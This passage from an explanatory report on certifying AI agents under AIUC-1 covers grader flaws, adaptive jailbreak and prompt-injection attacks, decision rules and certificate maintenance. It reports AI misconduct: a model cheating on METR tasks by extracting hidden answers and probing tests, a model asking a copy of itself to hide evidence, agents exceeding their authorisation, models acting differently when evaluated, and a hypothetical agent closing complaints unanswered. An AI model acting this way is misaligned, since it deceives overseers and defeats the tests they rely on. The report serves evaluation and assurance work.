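Limits on how often one user can contact the agent therefore matter a lot. At 20 conversations a day, 2,000 attempts take 100 days. An attacker can shorten this by opening more accounts, in which case the seller has to detect a pattern across them, such as fifty new customers all asking about gift notes. Limits on refunds reduce the damage when an attempt works. Neither limit makes the model harder to fool, so a test of the model alone would not measure their benefit.

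### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that every recorded pass was a real one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests that researchers use to compare agents and found serious errors in how they award passes. One of the tests, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, because the right outcome for some of them was to leave the booking unchanged and the grader counted doing nothing as success.

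A certification test could easily contain the same flaw. If the grader checks only that no money moved, the refund agent passes whenever it crashes, times out or misunderstands the tester. A report might then credit the agent with resisting an attack that never reached the model.

Testers can catch such errors by first trying the grader on an agent that does nothing and on another with its safeguards removed. If the inactive agent gets a good score for customer service, or the one without safeguards passes the attack scenarios, the grading is faulty.

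Testers can also measure how many failures the grader misses. Suppose a tester slips 200 transcripts with known failures among the others, and the grader catches 160. It misses one failure in five, so the bound for 5,000 clean runs should rise from 0.06% to about 0.075%. If it caught only half, the bound would be 0.12%. Even the adjusted bound may be too low, because planted failures tend to be more obvious than real ones.

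A grader that wrongly flags good runs creates extra review work. At a 1% error rate, it would produce about 50 false alarms in 5,000 good runs, which a person can review in a day or two. It therefore makes sense to set the grader to flag anything doubtful and have people clear the false alarms. A model used as a grader also needs some protection, because it reads transcripts full of text written to manipulate models.

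### Attackers who adapt

A fixed scenario contains the same attack however the agent responds. A real attacker reads the refusal, changes the message and tries again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using both human attackers and an automated search that kept whatever came closest to working. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

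Those were research defences, and the researchers had more skill and computing power than the average refund fraudster. A hard limit in the agent's refund tool would also reduce the loss from a successful attack. Still, the drop from near-perfect protection to almost none should make buyers cautious about any score from a fixed set of attacks. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because it assumes that future attacks resemble a random draw from the test set, and attackers choose whichever attack works.

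Sellers may also learn the tests in a quarterly library. An engineer who sees which runs failed can write filters for those runs, and the next score will improve more than the agent's security does. ToxiGen, the one benchmark that AIUC-1 names for harmful outputs, is a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, so any seller can practise on it. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's library lacks an attack, every agent AIUC certifies may be vulnerable to it.

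The remedy is to give skilled people time to attack the agent freely. Mindgard says AIUC-1 testing typically includes such manual attacks, including chains of steps that gradually lead the agent to misbehave. The testers should know how the safeguards work, since an attacker may find out, and should be free to change tactics after every reply.

A useful report on this kind of testing would state how much effort the testers made and what they achieved, which a pass rate leaves out. For example, it might say that two testers with access to the agent's instructions spent 40 hours each and obtained one unauthorised refund of $180, after 31 hours. The retailer can then compare that effort with what an attacker would gain. Few people would work for 31 hours to steal $180 once, but many would if they could then repeat the method on a thousand orders.

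### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and people were both better at recognising tests when the transcript showed an agent using tools, which is the kind of test AIUC runs.

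Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions by OpenAI models, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to the task. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed that someone was evaluating them than when they didn't.

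How far this applies to a refund agent is less certain. A model that hides information may have reason to conceal that from an evaluator, but accepting a false gift note is a mistake, which a model may make whether or not it suspects a test. Suspicion could still make the model more careful about everything it reads, and it would then perform better in tests than with customers.

Test data is often easy to recognize. The customer is called Jane Doe, the order number is 12345, and every conversation contains an attack. A tester can make the data more realistic by starting from real conversations, replacing the personal details, and inserting the attack halfway through an ordinary question about delivery. She can then ask a model to separate her test transcripts from genuine ones. If it can, she should find out which details it relied on and change them.

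She can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the agent fails 1% of the artificial runs and 4% of the realistic ones, the artificial test understates its failure rate. If the rates match, she has some evidence that recognising a test isn't affecting the result, although a capable model may have recognised both versions. Reading the model's displayed reasoning for remarks about being tested can help, but that reasoning is unreliable, so finding no such remarks proves little.

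The software around the model can also behave differently during tests. The seller may have given the tester's accounts stricter settings, perhaps only because an engineer set them up from a cautious template. To check, the tester can open a few accounts as an ordinary customer, without telling the seller which ones, and repeat some of the attacks there.

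## How a certification decision differs from a model evaluation

A model evaluation measures what a model or agent can do or tends to do, while a certification decision is a judgment about whether the agent meets the standard. After the tests, AIUC knows how many times the refund agent failed, but that count doesn't settle whether the agent should get a certificate.

Certification and model evaluation are easy to confuse because certification often includes an evaluation. A research group could publish the results of 1,000 adversarial test runs and leave readers to interpret them, while a certifier with the same results has to decide whether to certify the agent. It can do so only if someone has written down what the agent must achieve. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) therefore classes certification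 as "conformity assessment", which means checking something against specified requirements.

The retailer then decides for itself whether to use the agent. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, uses an unauthorised refund as an example and leaves the institution deploying the agent, not the assessor, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A retailer with very thin margins could reasonably turn down a certified agent.

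The table compares a typical outside evaluation of a model with AIUC-1 certification. The validity period and test interval come from Fin, and the description of the auditor's access comes from Sensiba.

| | Model evaluation | AIUC-1 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can this model do, or how often does it do something? | Does this agent meet the requirements that apply to it? |
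| Object | Usually a model, running in software that the evaluator chose | One agent with its own instructions, tools and permissions |
| Criterion | None needed; readers can compare the score with other models' scores | A named release of the standard |
| Access | Whatever the developer grants, from the public product to special versions | Production code, configuration and logs for the auditor; the running agent for the testers |
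| Output | A score, its uncertainty and the evaluator's observations | A certificate, and an audit report that includes test results |
| Period of validity | No end date, but the result describes only the version tested | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| Who answers for the result | The evaluator | AIUC for the certificate, the auditor for its findings |
| What would prove it wrong | A faulty task or grader, or a careful repeat with a different result | Evidence that the agent failed a requirement when AIUC certified it |

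The last row matters when something goes wrong. If a certified agent later pays a forged claim, the certificate may still have been correct, because a standard can tolerate a small failure rate. But the certificate was wrong from the start if the refund limit was switched off in production on the day of the decision, even if nobody exploited it.

### Testing laboratories and product certifiers

Other industries treat measuring and certifying as separate jobs with separate rules. Suppose a manufacturer wants a safety certificate for an electric kettle. A laboratory working under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, boils water in the kettle and reports how hot the handle gets. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 then uses that report and evidence about the factory to decide whether that model of kettle meets the safety standard.

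The laboratory tests one kettle, but the certifier's decision covers every kettle of that model, so the certifier also needs some assurance that the factory makes the others the same way. For the refund agent, the certifier needs evidence that customers get the same version and settings that the testers used.

A laboratory may also declare a pass or fail if its customer asks for one. Under ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), the laboratory and its customer must first be clear about the specification and how the laboratory will allow for uncertainty. The report must then identify which results the pass or fail statement covers, which parts of the specification they meet, and which decision rule the laboratory applied. So the laboratory can report that the kettle's handle passed the temperature limit, but the certifier still has to decide whether to certify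 the kettle.

One company can both evaluate an agent and certify it, provided it follows the rules for each job. Keeping the two jobs distinct makes mistakes easier to trace. If a certified kettle burns people, an investigator can check whether the laboratory measured the temperature wrongly or the certifier accepted a reading that was too high. If the report on an agent gives only a "passed" result, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the evaluation or the certification decision was wrong.

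### Six failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose a standard allowed the refund agent to fail in at most 1% of attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund, and the agent failed in 6 of 1,000 runs. (The limit is invented, since AIUC-1 publishes none.) The estimated failure rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3% if the runs are independent. There is about a 2.5% chance of six or more failures if the true rate is 0.2%, and the same chance of six or fewer if it is 1.3%.

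The measurement doesn't determine whether the agent passes. That depends on the decision rule, which turns an uncertain test result into pass or fail.

| Rule | Most failures allowed in 1,000 runs | Result for six failures |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate must not exceed 1% | 10 | Pass |
| The upper bound must not exceed 1% | 3 | Fail |
| The lower bound must not exceed 1% | 17 | Pass |

All three rules apply the same 1% limit but differ in who gets the benefit of the doubt. Under the second rule, the seller has to show that its agent meets the limit, while under the third, the tester has to show that it doesn't. The third rule would be strange for a safety certificate but makes sense for speeding tickets. ILAC cites a worked example in which the police must be 99.9% certain that a driver broke the speed limit, because a court may have to rely on the reading.

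Laboratories call the first rule "simple acceptance". Under it, they ignore uncertainty when they compare the result with the limit, although they may have to keep the uncertainty small. Under the second rule, they leave a safety margin, or guard band, between the limit in the standard (the tolerance limit, TL) and the highest result they will accept (the acceptance limit, AL). The width of the guard band is w = TL − AL. In the example, TL is 1% and AL is three failures in 1,000, or 0.3%, so the guard band is 0.7 percentage points wide.

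According to TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting an item under simple acceptance can be as high as 50% when the result is close to the limit. According to ILAC, a guard band as wide as the measurement's 95% uncertainty brings the risk of wrongly accepting an item below 2.5%. These percentages assume that measurement errors are normally distributed, which is only roughly true of small failure counts.

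ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. Six failures in 1,000 would be a conditional pass, because the estimate is below the limit but its uncertainty range extends above it. The retailer would learn more from this result than from a plain pass.

### Who bears a wrong decision

If the certifier passes an agent whose true failure rate is above 1%, the retailer pays for the extra wrong refunds. If the certifier fails an agent whose true rate is below 1%, the seller loses sales and may spend money on repairs the standard didn't require. Statisticians call the probabilities of these two errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. With a fixed number of runs, a certifier can reduce one only by increasing the other.

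The next table gives the chance that an agent passes a test of 1,000 independent runs under the first two rules.

| True failure rate | Passes if the estimate is at most 1% | Passes if the upper bound is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 26% |
| 1.2% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

The stricter rule rejects nearly all the bad agents, but also about three in four agents that fail only half as often as the standard allows. Simple acceptance treats the sellers of those agents fairly, but it lets through about a third of the agents with a true failure rate of 1.2%. That may be good enough for small refunds, but where a failure could injure someone, the certifier should use the stricter upper-bound rule and accept that it will reject some good agents.

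More testing reduces both risks. With 15 failures in 2,500 runs, the estimate is still 0.6%, but the upper bound falls just below 1%, so the agent passes under either rule. A seller that is confident in its agent might therefore offer to pay for a longer test.

It has to make that offer before the test starts. Once the six failures are known, the choice of rule decides the outcome, and the seller will find good arguments for simple acceptance. The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. If the seller of an agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% may take the 1,000-run test three times and keep the best result, the agent's chance of passing under simple acceptance rises from 35% to about 72%. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement. For an agent, the agreement should also cover what counts as a failure, what happens to runs that crash,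 and when the seller may retest. After a repair, the tester should start a new count, because the old runs came from a different agent.

ILAC's approach assumes that whoever receives the pass or fail also chooses the rule and accepts the risk. This works when a factory sends its own thermometer to a laboratory, because the factory bears the loss if the thermometer is wrong. With the refund agent, the seller orders the certification, but the retailer loses money if the certifier wrongly passes the agent, so the seller's agreement to a lenient rule doesn't protect the retailer. The standard owner should therefore set the rule in the standard or publish it, so that buyers can judge it before they rely on a certificate.

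### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator can decline to choose between conflicting results. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

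GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement.

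That result was useful for an evaluation because it showed readers how uncertain the model's time horizon was and that the model cheats. METR had no pass mark for time horizons, so it didn't need to pick one figure.

Under a hypothetical standard that barred models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on the estimates alone if cheating counted as failure, and fail under the other two treatments. If the standard used the interval instead, even METR's standard treatment would be inconclusive, because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. A certifier would also need to set a rule on cheating before the test, and a provision for refusing a certificate when the test doesn't produce a usable result.

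The certifier might also care about the cheating itself, whereas METR had to deal with it because it distorted a measurement of ability. If a refund agent accessed restricted information to complete a task, that could breach D003, AIUC-1's requirement on unsafe tool calls, however able the agent was. But the certifier couldn't tell from METR's cheating rate how often an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol does this, since METR believes the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

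### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model can affect its score even more than the wording of a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

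The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The best-scoring runs cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

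Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than the model scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. But many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, as it admits, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for the older model.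 The two settings were again keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations.

A company that builds a refund agent on Astra writes its own software around the model. If that software shortens long chats to save money and drops the line in which the agent confirmed a refund ten minutes earlier, the agent may pay the same customer twice. Neither benchmark score would have predicted this. The software can also make the agent safer than the model alone, for example by blocking a second refund on the same order. A certifier therefore has to test the seller's agent and can't rely on the model's scores.

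### A developer's own risk thresholds

AI developers also make decisions that fall between an evaluation and a certification. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one called "Critical" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests each model and, if it decides the model has crossed a threshold, adds safeguards or holds the model back. Under version 2 of the framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

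OpenAI's decision to declare a model below the threshold resembles a certification decision, because it judges a particular model against a written criterion. But OpenAI also wrote the criterion, runs many of the tests, and can revise the framework. It doesn't need an outside body's agreement to make the declaration, and no outside body can withdraw it.

The two errors also hurt different people. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI bears the expense of unnecessary safeguards and a delayed product. If it wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. A developer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to interpret unclear results in its own favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

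METR, an outside evaluator, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because the time horizons were unreliable, it based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails.

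METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A certifier would have the same problem if applicants could stop it from publishing a decision to refuse them certification.

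AIUC advises banks to have people who are not involved in development challenge the thresholds and test plans for their riskier AI systems. An AI developer could do the same without waiting for an outside certification scheme. This would help most if those people saw the thresholds before the test results came in.

Developers' own safety scores call for similar care. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model goes beyond what it is authorised to do when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. OpenAI designed the test in response to an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The result is good evidence of improvement on a known problem, but as with AIUC's tests, the strength of a zero result depends on the number of runs. OpenAI presents the result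 as a comparison between two models, so a buyer would still have to decide what rate is acceptable for its own use.

### What a certificate covers that an evaluation doesn't

The retailer couldn't tell from a perfect score on a model evaluation whether the seller could investigate a wrong refund. That depends on the seller's logs, which AIUC-1 requires. An evaluator who runs the model on its own computers never sees those logs.

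An evaluator doesn't normally read the seller's contracts or check how it chose its suppliers. Under AIUC-1's requirement E006, the seller must assess the company that provides its underlying model before approving it. The assessment covers matters such as data handling and security, and the seller should record how it verified the answers, for example which certifications it reviewed. If the model provider is later found to have kept customers' messages, the retailer can find out whether the seller had looked into how the provider handled data.

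Human approval is another example. The model might try to issue a $900 refund, but the payment won't go through if the software requires an employee's approval and the employee refuses. A test of the model alone would record a failure, while an audit that included this optional control could show that the safeguard works.

Much of this work requires an auditor more than a tester. Evaluators could examine the same things if given access and asked to, but they would then be doing an audit.

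Certification also relies on model evaluations in places. AIUC-1's only core control for cyberattack misuse (F001), as for catastrophic misuse, is to supply the model developer's own test results. The published text sets no minimum standard for those results. An auditor can confirm that the seller has them, but if the developer's tests were poor, the certificate will have the same weakness.

### What an evaluation can find that a certificate won't

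An evaluator can report any interesting finding, even if no requirement covers it, while a certification report would have no obvious place for such a finding. For example, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people to solve its games, but in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra had also invented a compact notation for tracking the objects and rules of each game.

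A model evaluation can also reveal risks it wasn't designed to measure. METR set out to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and ended up reporting that the model cheated. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A certifier might learn of something similar during an audit, but could refuse the certificate only if the behaviour breached a requirement.

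Suppose the refund agent learns that closing a complaint counts as solving it, and starts closing difficult ones without answering them. It uses a tool it is allowed to use, reveals no private data and makes no false statement. An evaluator who read the transcripts could report this at once as a serious fault, but an AIUC-1 auditor would have trouble finding a requirement that clearly forbids it, unless the seller had itself listed neglected complaints as a risk. In that case, C012 would require an outside party to test for it.

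A standard owner can narrow this gap by asking testers to report faults outside the requirements and using those reports in the next revision. But AIUC shouldn't refuse a certificate over an unwritten rule, because sellers need to know in advance what the standard requires. AIUC could instead describe the problem in the report, where the retailer would see it and could decide not to buy.

Evaluations have blind spots too. A benchmark with fixed tasks can miss as much as a checklist, and ARC Prize stresses that its games are far simpler than the real world. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal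 systems, and the seller of a refund agent can't grant that access because it only rents the model.

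## Issuing, maintaining and withdrawing a certificate

The seller of the refund agent only rents its model, so the agent's behaviour can change while its certificate is valid, even if the seller changes no code. A certification scheme therefore needs rules for what happens after it issues a certificate. Public accounts of AIUC-1 describe fairly well how a seller gets a certificate but contain much less about how it could lose one.

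### From the auditor's report to the certificate

At the end of an audit, Sensiba combines the operational, legal, governance and technical evidence, judges it against the requirements and issues a final report. It sends the report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The report includes results from the technical tests, which AIUC ran itself.

The seller receives the certificate, the report and a badge for its website and sales material. Fin also lists a "signoff" between the report and the certificate but doesn't say who signs.

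Most audits find at least one nonconformity, a documented failure to meet a requirement, before that point. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifying management systems, classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and as minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can count as a major one, because they suggest that a whole process has broken down.

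By that test, old code that lets refunds above $200 skip the approval check would be major. A repair record without a deadline would be minor, unless half the records lacked one.

To close a nonconformity, the seller has to repair the fault and find its cause. It can switch off the old refund path in an afternoon, but if the engineers added the approval check to the new refund function and nobody had a list of the old ones, other old paths may also lack the check. PJR, which certifies aerospace suppliers, treats repairing the fault and finding its cause as separate duties, so a supplier that has shown it meets the requirements again must still send evidence about the root cause.

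Under the ISO rules, the certification body must verify that a company has fixed any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to fix it is enough, and BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* lists an accepted plan among the conditions for a certificate. A company can therefore hold a valid ISO certificate before it has fixed its minor nonconformities.

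It is less clear what AIUC accepts, because the public accounts of AIUC-1 don't describe grades of nonconformity. Sensiba writes that the seller remediates vulnerabilities before certification, while Fin writes that the seller mitigates them, which could mean they are reduced but still present. Fin's word is probably more accurate, since hardly any agent will resist every attack and AIUC advises that a report on an agent should record the remaining risk.

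### Who takes the decision

The ISO rule that bars auditors from making the certification decision still allows a colleague at the same firm to make it. Although the colleague may be reluctant to overrule people she works with every day, she isn't defending her own findings.

AIUC-1 separates the auditor from the issuer more sharply, because they are different companies. AIUC's own role is the weak point, because Schellman says AIUC both advises the applicant and tests the agent. AIUC could keep the certification decision separate, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires of product certifiers, by assigning it to an employee who had neither tested the agent nor advised the applicant. It may already do this, but the public accounts don't identify its reviewers, their qualifications or their independence from the testers.

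They don't mention refusals either. There may be very few, because applicants fix their agents before the final audit, and an applicant that couldn't would probably give up quietly. Buyers would therefore learn little from a low number of refusals. They would learn more if AIUC published how many applicants started the process and how many finished it.

ISO certifiers must have an appeals process that excludes anyone who carried out the audit or made the decision. BSI also publishes its grounds for refusing a certificate, which include misleading use of its services. No comparable appeals procedure for AIUC-1 appears to be public, so a seller that AIUC turned down would have to check its contract for a way to appeal.

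### How long a certificate lasts

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC must test the agent at least every three months during that time, and the operational, legal and technical controls are reviewed once a year.

Because the tests are quarterly and the audit is annual, some faults can go unnoticed for longer than others. If a change to the refund agent's instructions makes it easier to deceive, AIUC's testers may notice within three months. If the seller stops keeping logs or lets its plan for data breaches go out of date, the agent will behave as before in the tests, and people outside the company might not notice until the next annual audit.

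An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The first stage covers the documents and design of the management system, and the second covers how it works in practice. Auditors then return for smaller annual surveillance audits, typically 9 to 12 months and 21 to 24 months after certification, according to *Module 5* of StartISO's online course.

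A SOC 2 Type II report gives an accountant's opinion on a past period, which Fini puts at six to twelve months. The report has no period of validity, and the opinion doesn't cover later dates. Buyers usually want a new report every year, and a seller may fill the gap between reports with a letter, which the accountant doesn't check, stating that its controls haven't changed.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II |
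|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 months from certification | Three years from certification | A past period, often six to twelve months |
| Outside checks in between | Tests of the agent at least every three months | A surveillance audit every year | None until the next examination |
| At the end | A new annual review of the controls | A full recertification audit | A report on the next period |
| If a control fails midway | No public procedure | Suspension, then a narrower scope or withdrawal | The accountant lists the failure in the next report |

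A three-year certificate would make little sense for an AI agent, because the agent could run on three different models in that time, even though the seller's rules for assigning responsibility may stay the same.

### The refund agent after certification

Suppose AIUC finishes testing the refund agent on 27 November, the auditor completes her work after the holidays, and AIUC issues the certificate on 15 January. The next test is due by 27 February if the three months run from the last test, but not until 15 April if they run from the date of the certificate. In the second case, the agent could go more than four and a half months without a test. It is unclear from the public accounts which is right. In this example, AIUC counts from the last test and retests the agent on 25 February, 18 May and 17 August.

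In January, the retailer can assess the agent better than at any other time that year. If it asks for the report, it can see which version AIUC certified, which model and tools that version used, and how the agent performed in the tests.

On 10 March the model provider retires the old model, and the seller moves the agent to its successor. Under E004, someone at the seller would very likely have to formally approve the change. The standard also covers testing before deployment, which the seller can do itself. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the seller must tell AIUC, or whether AIUC would test the new model before the next planned test date. In the example, customers use the new model for nearly ten weeks before an outside tester tests it. The retailer can spot the change only if it has the full scope statement and the seller mentions the new model.

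AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires certified healthcare organisations to report any change that could affect the scope of their certification, and AACI then reviews the change's impact. AIUC could similarly require notice of a new model, a new tool or a higher spending limit, and rerun the most important attacks within two weeks. Requiring notice of every edit to an agent's instructions would be a bad rule, because sellers would put off small repairs to avoid the paperwork.

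The May retest goes well. A week later, on 25 May, the seller adds a tool that issues store credit. The original scope excluded store credit, so the certificate does not cover it, but the badge on the seller's website does not change. The retailer may read about store credit in the seller's product news and assume that the certificate covers it. The new tool can also weaken a safeguard that the auditor did examine. If the refund tool checks an order only for earlier refunds, a customer could collect store credit for a camera and then a refund for it as well. The published requirements on tool calls apply to the agent, but it is unclear whether the seller has to apply for a wider scope or whether AIUC will include the tool in its next test.

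Suppose the release AIUC publishes in July changes human approval for sensitive actions from a supplemental control to a core one. The certificate is still correct because it refers to the release AIUC used in January. It is unclear whether the seller has to meet the new rule immediately, at the next retest, or at the annual review in January. The annual review seems most likely because the auditor examines the controls only then.

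Owners of other certification schemes set a date by which certificate holders must meet revised requirements. UL Solutions' *Certification Requirement Change FAQs* says that UL, which certifies product safety, sets an effective date for the revised requirements and sends certified customers a timeline for submitting samples or information. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, had three years to move to its 2022 edition. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so it can't allow nearly that long, but it could state in each release when existing certificate holders must comply.

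In the August retest, testers plant false return notices in order records, and the agent wrongly pays out in 14 of 1,200 runs, nine times in store credit and five times as a refund. The seller can argue that store credit is outside the scope, but it can't argue that about refunds. Fin states only that technical testing "is required at least every 3 months to keep the certificate valid". The seller has literally met that condition, because the test took place. AIUC surely expects a repair, but the public accounts don't specify a deadline or whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime.

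The retailer would probably hear nothing. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for evidence from the most recent quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In August, the retailer would learn more from that evidence than from everything it received in January.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Certifiers normally suspend a certificate before they withdraw it. The Norwegian certification company DNV defines suspension as a "time-limited invalidation" and withdrawal as a permanent one in its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*. DNV may start the process when a client doesn't respond adequately to nonconformities, prevents a scheduled audit, or has a certified management system that no longer matches the company, for example after an acquisition. A similar ground for AI agents would cover the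 refund agent's new model and new tool.

Under TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, a suspended client receives a letter with the reason, the corrections that TUV USA expects and instructions for an appeal. In the letter, TUV USA also states that the certificate is temporarily invalid and asks the client to remove every reference to it from the client's website. If TUV USA gets no evidence of the corrections within six months, it withdraws the certificate. PJR gives aerospace suppliers less time. It can suspend a supplier that hasn't restored conformance within 60 days, and the supplier then has 30 days from the date of the letter to prove that it has done so.

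Six months would be far too long for the refund agent, because that is half the certificate's term and anyone who knows the trick with the return notice could use it thousands of times. Even thirty days is generous, since the seller can switch off automatic refunds the same day.

If an agent fails a test on refunds, AIUC might not have to suspend the whole certificate. BIS's *Cancellation & Suspension* describes how India's standards body can narrow a certificate's scope if a suspended company doesn't fix the problem. Within days of the failed test, AIUC could similarly remove refunds from the scope until the agent passes again. A retailer using the agent could still rely on the findings about customer data.

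A withdrawal can also apply retroactively. DNV withdrew the product certificates it had issued since 1 January 2014 to Jiangsu Guangtong Marine Valve, a Chinese manufacturer, because of concerns about the material declarations for its valve housings. If AIUC cancelled a certificate because the seller had shown the auditor forged logs, a buyer would need to know that the certificate had been unsound from the first day, as well as the cancellation date.

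### Public registers

A certificate saved as a PDF looks the same after the certifier has withdrawn it, so buyers need somewhere to check whether it is still valid. DNV publishes a list of recently suspended and withdrawn certificates for ship materials and components, giving each manufacturer's name and the reason. PJR marks a supplier as suspended in OASIS, the aerospace industry's database.

Companies certified to AIUC-1 can ask the Cloud Security Alliance to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its STAR registry. The June 2026 announcement didn't explain how the Alliance would learn that a certificate had lapsed, or who would remove the mark.

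A registry entry may not show whether a certificate is still valid. In late August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), on a company that sells customer-service agents, still gave 22 July 2025 as the date when the AIUC-1 entry was "created or renewed". The Alliance announced the AIUC-1 mark only in June 2026, so this is probably the date of the certificate. If so, the certificate's 12 months had run out about five weeks earlier. Ada may well have renewed it without anyone updating the registry, but a retailer couldn't tell from the entry.

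The version number in the registry doesn't identify the quarterly release either. Ada's entry and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026), dated 13 April 2026, both list "AIUC-1 v1.0", although AIUC changed 26 requirements between the dates of the two entries.

AIUC is well placed to run a better register because it issues every certificate and carries out every test. Each entry would need only the agent's name, scope and release, the dates of issue, expiry and last test, and the current status. Sellers might object that publicly listing an agent as "suspended" would attract attackers. AIUC could address this by withholding the reason until the seller had fixed the problem.

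### Reading a certificate

The table shows how much an accounting firm that wants to buy Fieldguide's agents can learn from Fieldguide's announcement of 6 May 2026 and its entry in the registry.

| What to check | What is public | What to ask Fieldguide for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Field Agents" | The scope statement, with the agents, models, tools and data flows |
| Version of the standard | "AIUC-1 v1.0" | The quarterly release |
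| Last retest | Testing "at least quarterly", without dates | The date and results of the latest test |
| Open exceptions | Nothing | A list, with the deadline for each repair |
| Full report | A reference to Fieldguide's Trust Center for more information | The report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |

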